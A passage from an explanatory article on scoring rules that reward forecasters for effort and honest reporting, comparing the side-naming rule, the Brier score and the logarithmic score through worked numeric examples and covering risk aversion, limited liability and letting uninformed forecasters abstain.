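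*Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) considers an employer who knows which signals the forecaster might have, but not which one the forecaster does have. A teacher, for instance, may want every student to grade assignments carefully, though some will learn more from careful reading than others. The paper looks for the scoring rule that maximises the forecaster's gain from the least useful possible signal, and finds that the Brier and logarithmic scores are each optimal in some cases.

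### Effort against detail

The side-naming rule pays the same for a report of 70% as for one of 90%, so it is proper but not strictly proper. In the general method for constructing proper rules, each report selects a line that touches the curve, and all reports along a straight piece of the curve select the same line.

The lost detail matters to some users of the forecast but not to others. For the stallholder who can spend £50 to prevent a £100 loss, replacing Ann's forecasts with Ben's saves £10 a day, and replacing them with Dora's saves £20. These savings are in the same proportion as the side-naming gains of 0.2 and 0.4, because the stallholder only needs to know whether rain is more likely than not. The farmer who can prevent the same loss for £20 should buy protection when the chance of rain is 30% but not when it is 10%, so a report that means only "below 50%" doesn't help the farmer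 decide.

The side-naming rule also pays nothing for evidence that cannot change which side the forecaster names. Suppose a forecaster who believes 70% could take a second reading that would move them to 85% or 55%. The reading is worth 0.0225 under the Brier score and nothing under the side-naming rule, because both beliefs are above 50%.

The employer can restore strictness by mixing the two payments. If the Brier score determines 10% of the payment, a false report costs the forecaster a tenth of the usual Brier penalty.

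| Share of payment from the Brier score | Gain from Ben's instrument | Gain from Dora's knowledge | Gain from the second reading | Loss from reporting 90% when believing 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.184 | 0.376 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 50% | 0.120 | 0.280 | 0.011 | 0.020 |
| 100% | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.023 | 0.040 |

Li and colleagues argue that the difference between proper and strictly proper rules is not meaningful when designing for effort, because the employer can make the added strictness as small as they like. A tiny Brier share does reduce effort very little, but it also creates only a tiny penalty for misreporting. With a maximum payment of £100 and a 10% share, reporting 90% instead of an honest 70% costs the forecaster 40p on average. The students in Danz and colleagues' experiment often misreported when the penalties were small, so an employer who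 needs detailed probabilities should probably make the Brier share large.

### Rewarding precision

Neyman's thesis includes work with Georgy Noarov and Matthew Weinberg on an expert who can keep collecting evidence. The expert again starts by considering every bias of a coin equally likely, but decides after each toss whether to pay for another. Weather services face a similar choice when they estimate the chance of rain from repeated computer simulations, each taking computing time.

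To compare rules fairly, Neyman scales them so that an uninformed expert expects 0 and an expert who knows the bias exactly expects 1 on average. Let G(x) be the payment an honest expert expects with belief x, and G″(x) the curvature of that graph. The incentivization index for squared error is

the average of √(x(1 − x)/G″(x)) over all x from 0 to 1.

If tosses are cheap enough, the rule with the lower index leads to the smaller expected squared error. The index is 0.080 for the Brier score, 0.073 for the logarithmic score, and 0.072 for a rule that penalises the expert by √((1 − p)/p), where p is the probability the expert gave to what happened. Neyman finds that this last rule is very close to the best possible. An employer using the Brier score would have to raise the payments by about 20% to get the same precision as with the logarithmic score.

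The rules differ in the beliefs at which they most encourage effort. After n tosses that leave the expert with belief q, one more toss is worth about q(1 − q)G″(q)/(2(n + 3)²). Under the Brier score, this value is highest when q is near 50%. With b at £100 and tosses at 10p, an expert who looks only one toss ahead stops after seven tails in a row, but takes 13 tosses if heads and tails stay level. Under the logarithmic score, G″(q) cancels the factor q(1 − q), so the expert takes about the same number of tosses whatever the results.

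An employer who cares mainly about rare, very large errors may prefer the Brier score. Neyman finds it close to optimal for reducing the average sixteenth power of the error. Errors tend to be largest for coins near 50%, and a forecaster paid by the Brier score tosses those coins the most.

Under all these rules, the typical error shrinks only with the fourth root of the cost of a toss, so the employer must pay 16 times as much to halve it. Neyman proves this for costs approaching zero, and his simulations suggest that the ranking of rules also holds at more realistic costs.

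Li and colleagues' V does badly in this model because it has no curvature away from its point, so it soon gives the expert no reason to continue. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Li and colleagues limit every payment, and their forecaster decides only once whether to look. Neyman limits the average payment, so a single logarithmic penalty can be arbitrarily large.

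### What the models assume

Li and colleagues assume that the employer and the forecaster agree on the base rate. The employer doesn't have to know what the signal costs, because a larger gain from looking at the signal persuades more people to look, whatever their costs. Li and colleagues also describe later research in which forecasters can choose how hard to work. In that case, the employer benefits from offering several V-shaped rules and letting people with different costs choose among them.

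Many of these models also assume limited liability, so the forecaster never has to pay the employer. This makes information more expensive. When the side-naming rule pays up to £25, Ann could earn an average of £12.50 by guessing. The employer must therefore pay her an average of £22.50 to do £10 worth of work. If the employer could charge her an entry fee of £12.50, the net payment would fall to £10. *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* (2022) keeps limited liability but drops the upper limit on payments, and looks for the rule with the lowest expected payment.

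Less reliable signals require a larger maximum payment. According to *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022), if a signal costs c and reveals the answer with probability p, the employer needs a maximum payment of at least 2c/p. A £10 signal that reveals the answer half the time therefore requires a maximum payment of at least £40.

Risk aversion changes both what forecasters report and how much effort they make. Liu and Saona study forecasters whose dislike of risk doesn't depend on how much money they have. They show that, except for reports of 0% and 100%, only two kinds of fixed payment rule are proper for all such forecasters. One ignores the report, and the other pays a higher amount if the outcome the forecaster called more likely happens and a lower amount if it doesn't. A rule that includes some of the Brier score is neither kind, so it is no longer proper for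 some of these forecasters.

Under the side-naming rule, a signal that is right 75% of the time is worth 0.25 to someone indifferent to risk. In Liu and Saona's example, a moderately risk-averse person would pay slightly more for it, 0.263, because it also makes the payment less uncertain. An extremely risk-averse person would pay almost nothing for it, because they would still have a one-in-four chance of receiving no payment.

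All these payments require an outcome to score against. Without one, an evaluator might pay people for agreeing with each other, but this can reward evidence that takes little effort to find. Kong and Schoenebeck give the example of asking which American state is closest to Africa. The answer is Maine, but most people guess Florida, so someone who has looked it up may still say Florida to match the others. They assume that better-informed people can predict what less-informed people will say. Under their solution, the evaluator asks for both answers and pays more for the one that took more effort to find.

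### Evidence on scores and effort

People may not respond to small incentives as the forecasters in these models do. The advantage of proper rules in the studies that Danz and colleagues cite could reflect more honesty, more effort or both. Sun's comparison of the time people spent doesn't settle this, because it tested the effect of explaining the payments, not of changing how much people could earn from extra information.

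AlphaBet's success in finding more useful articles suggests that a forecaster can learn from its scores where to look for information. It is weak evidence about whether people would spend time or money searching.

A more direct experiment would offer people the same signal at a range of prices under each rule. If the theory is right and both rules have the same maximum payment, people scored by the side-naming rule should be willing to pay five times as much for Ben's instrument as people scored by the Brier score.

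### Letting the uninformed abstain

The side-naming rule forces Ann to guess, and her arbitrary "rain" looks the same as Dora's informed one. The Brier payment lets her avoid guessing by reporting 50%, which earns 0.75 whether or not it rains, and no guess has a higher expected payment. But neither rule lets her say that she doesn't know.

The employer could publish the base rate and treat silence as a forecast of that number. The payment would be the Brier score of the base rate minus the forecaster's own. A forecaster who stays silent then earns zero. If Ann reports r instead, she expects to lose (r − 0.5)². Dora gains 0.24 when the outcome she thinks more likely happens and loses 0.56 when it doesn't, so she gains 0.16 on average. If the employer adds up these payments instead of averaging them, nobody gains by staying silent to protect an average.

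Under limited liability, the employer can't make Dora pay 0.56, and has to offer a fee for abstaining instead. Suppose the side-naming rule also pays 0.6 to anyone who abstains. Ann takes the fee, while Ben and Dora still answer because they expect 0.7 and 0.9. But the fee also reduces Ann's incentive to become informed. Her gain from acquiring Ben's instrument falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and her gain from acquiring Dora's knowledge falls from 0.4 to 0.3.

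Someone who faces several questions could abstain on all but one, as Li and colleagues suggest for students who mark each other's work. Suppose there are ten criteria, a typical essay has a 50% chance of meeting each, and careful reading has a 10% chance of settling each one. If the teacher applies the side-naming rule to every criterion and averages the payments, reading the essay raises a student's expected payment by only 0.05. If students can choose, after reading, the one criterion that counts, they have a 65% chance of knowing at least one answer for certain, and reading raises the expected payment by 0.33.

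These schemes work only for people who know they are uninformed. The loan forecaster says 20% every time, but only 2% of borrowers default. If silence counted as a forecast of 2%, they would lose an average of 0.032 per loan by answering. But if they sincerely believe 20%, they expect to gain 0.032 per loan, so they will answer. Carl wouldn't abstain either, because he expects to beat the base rate by 0.16 a day, although on average he only matches it.
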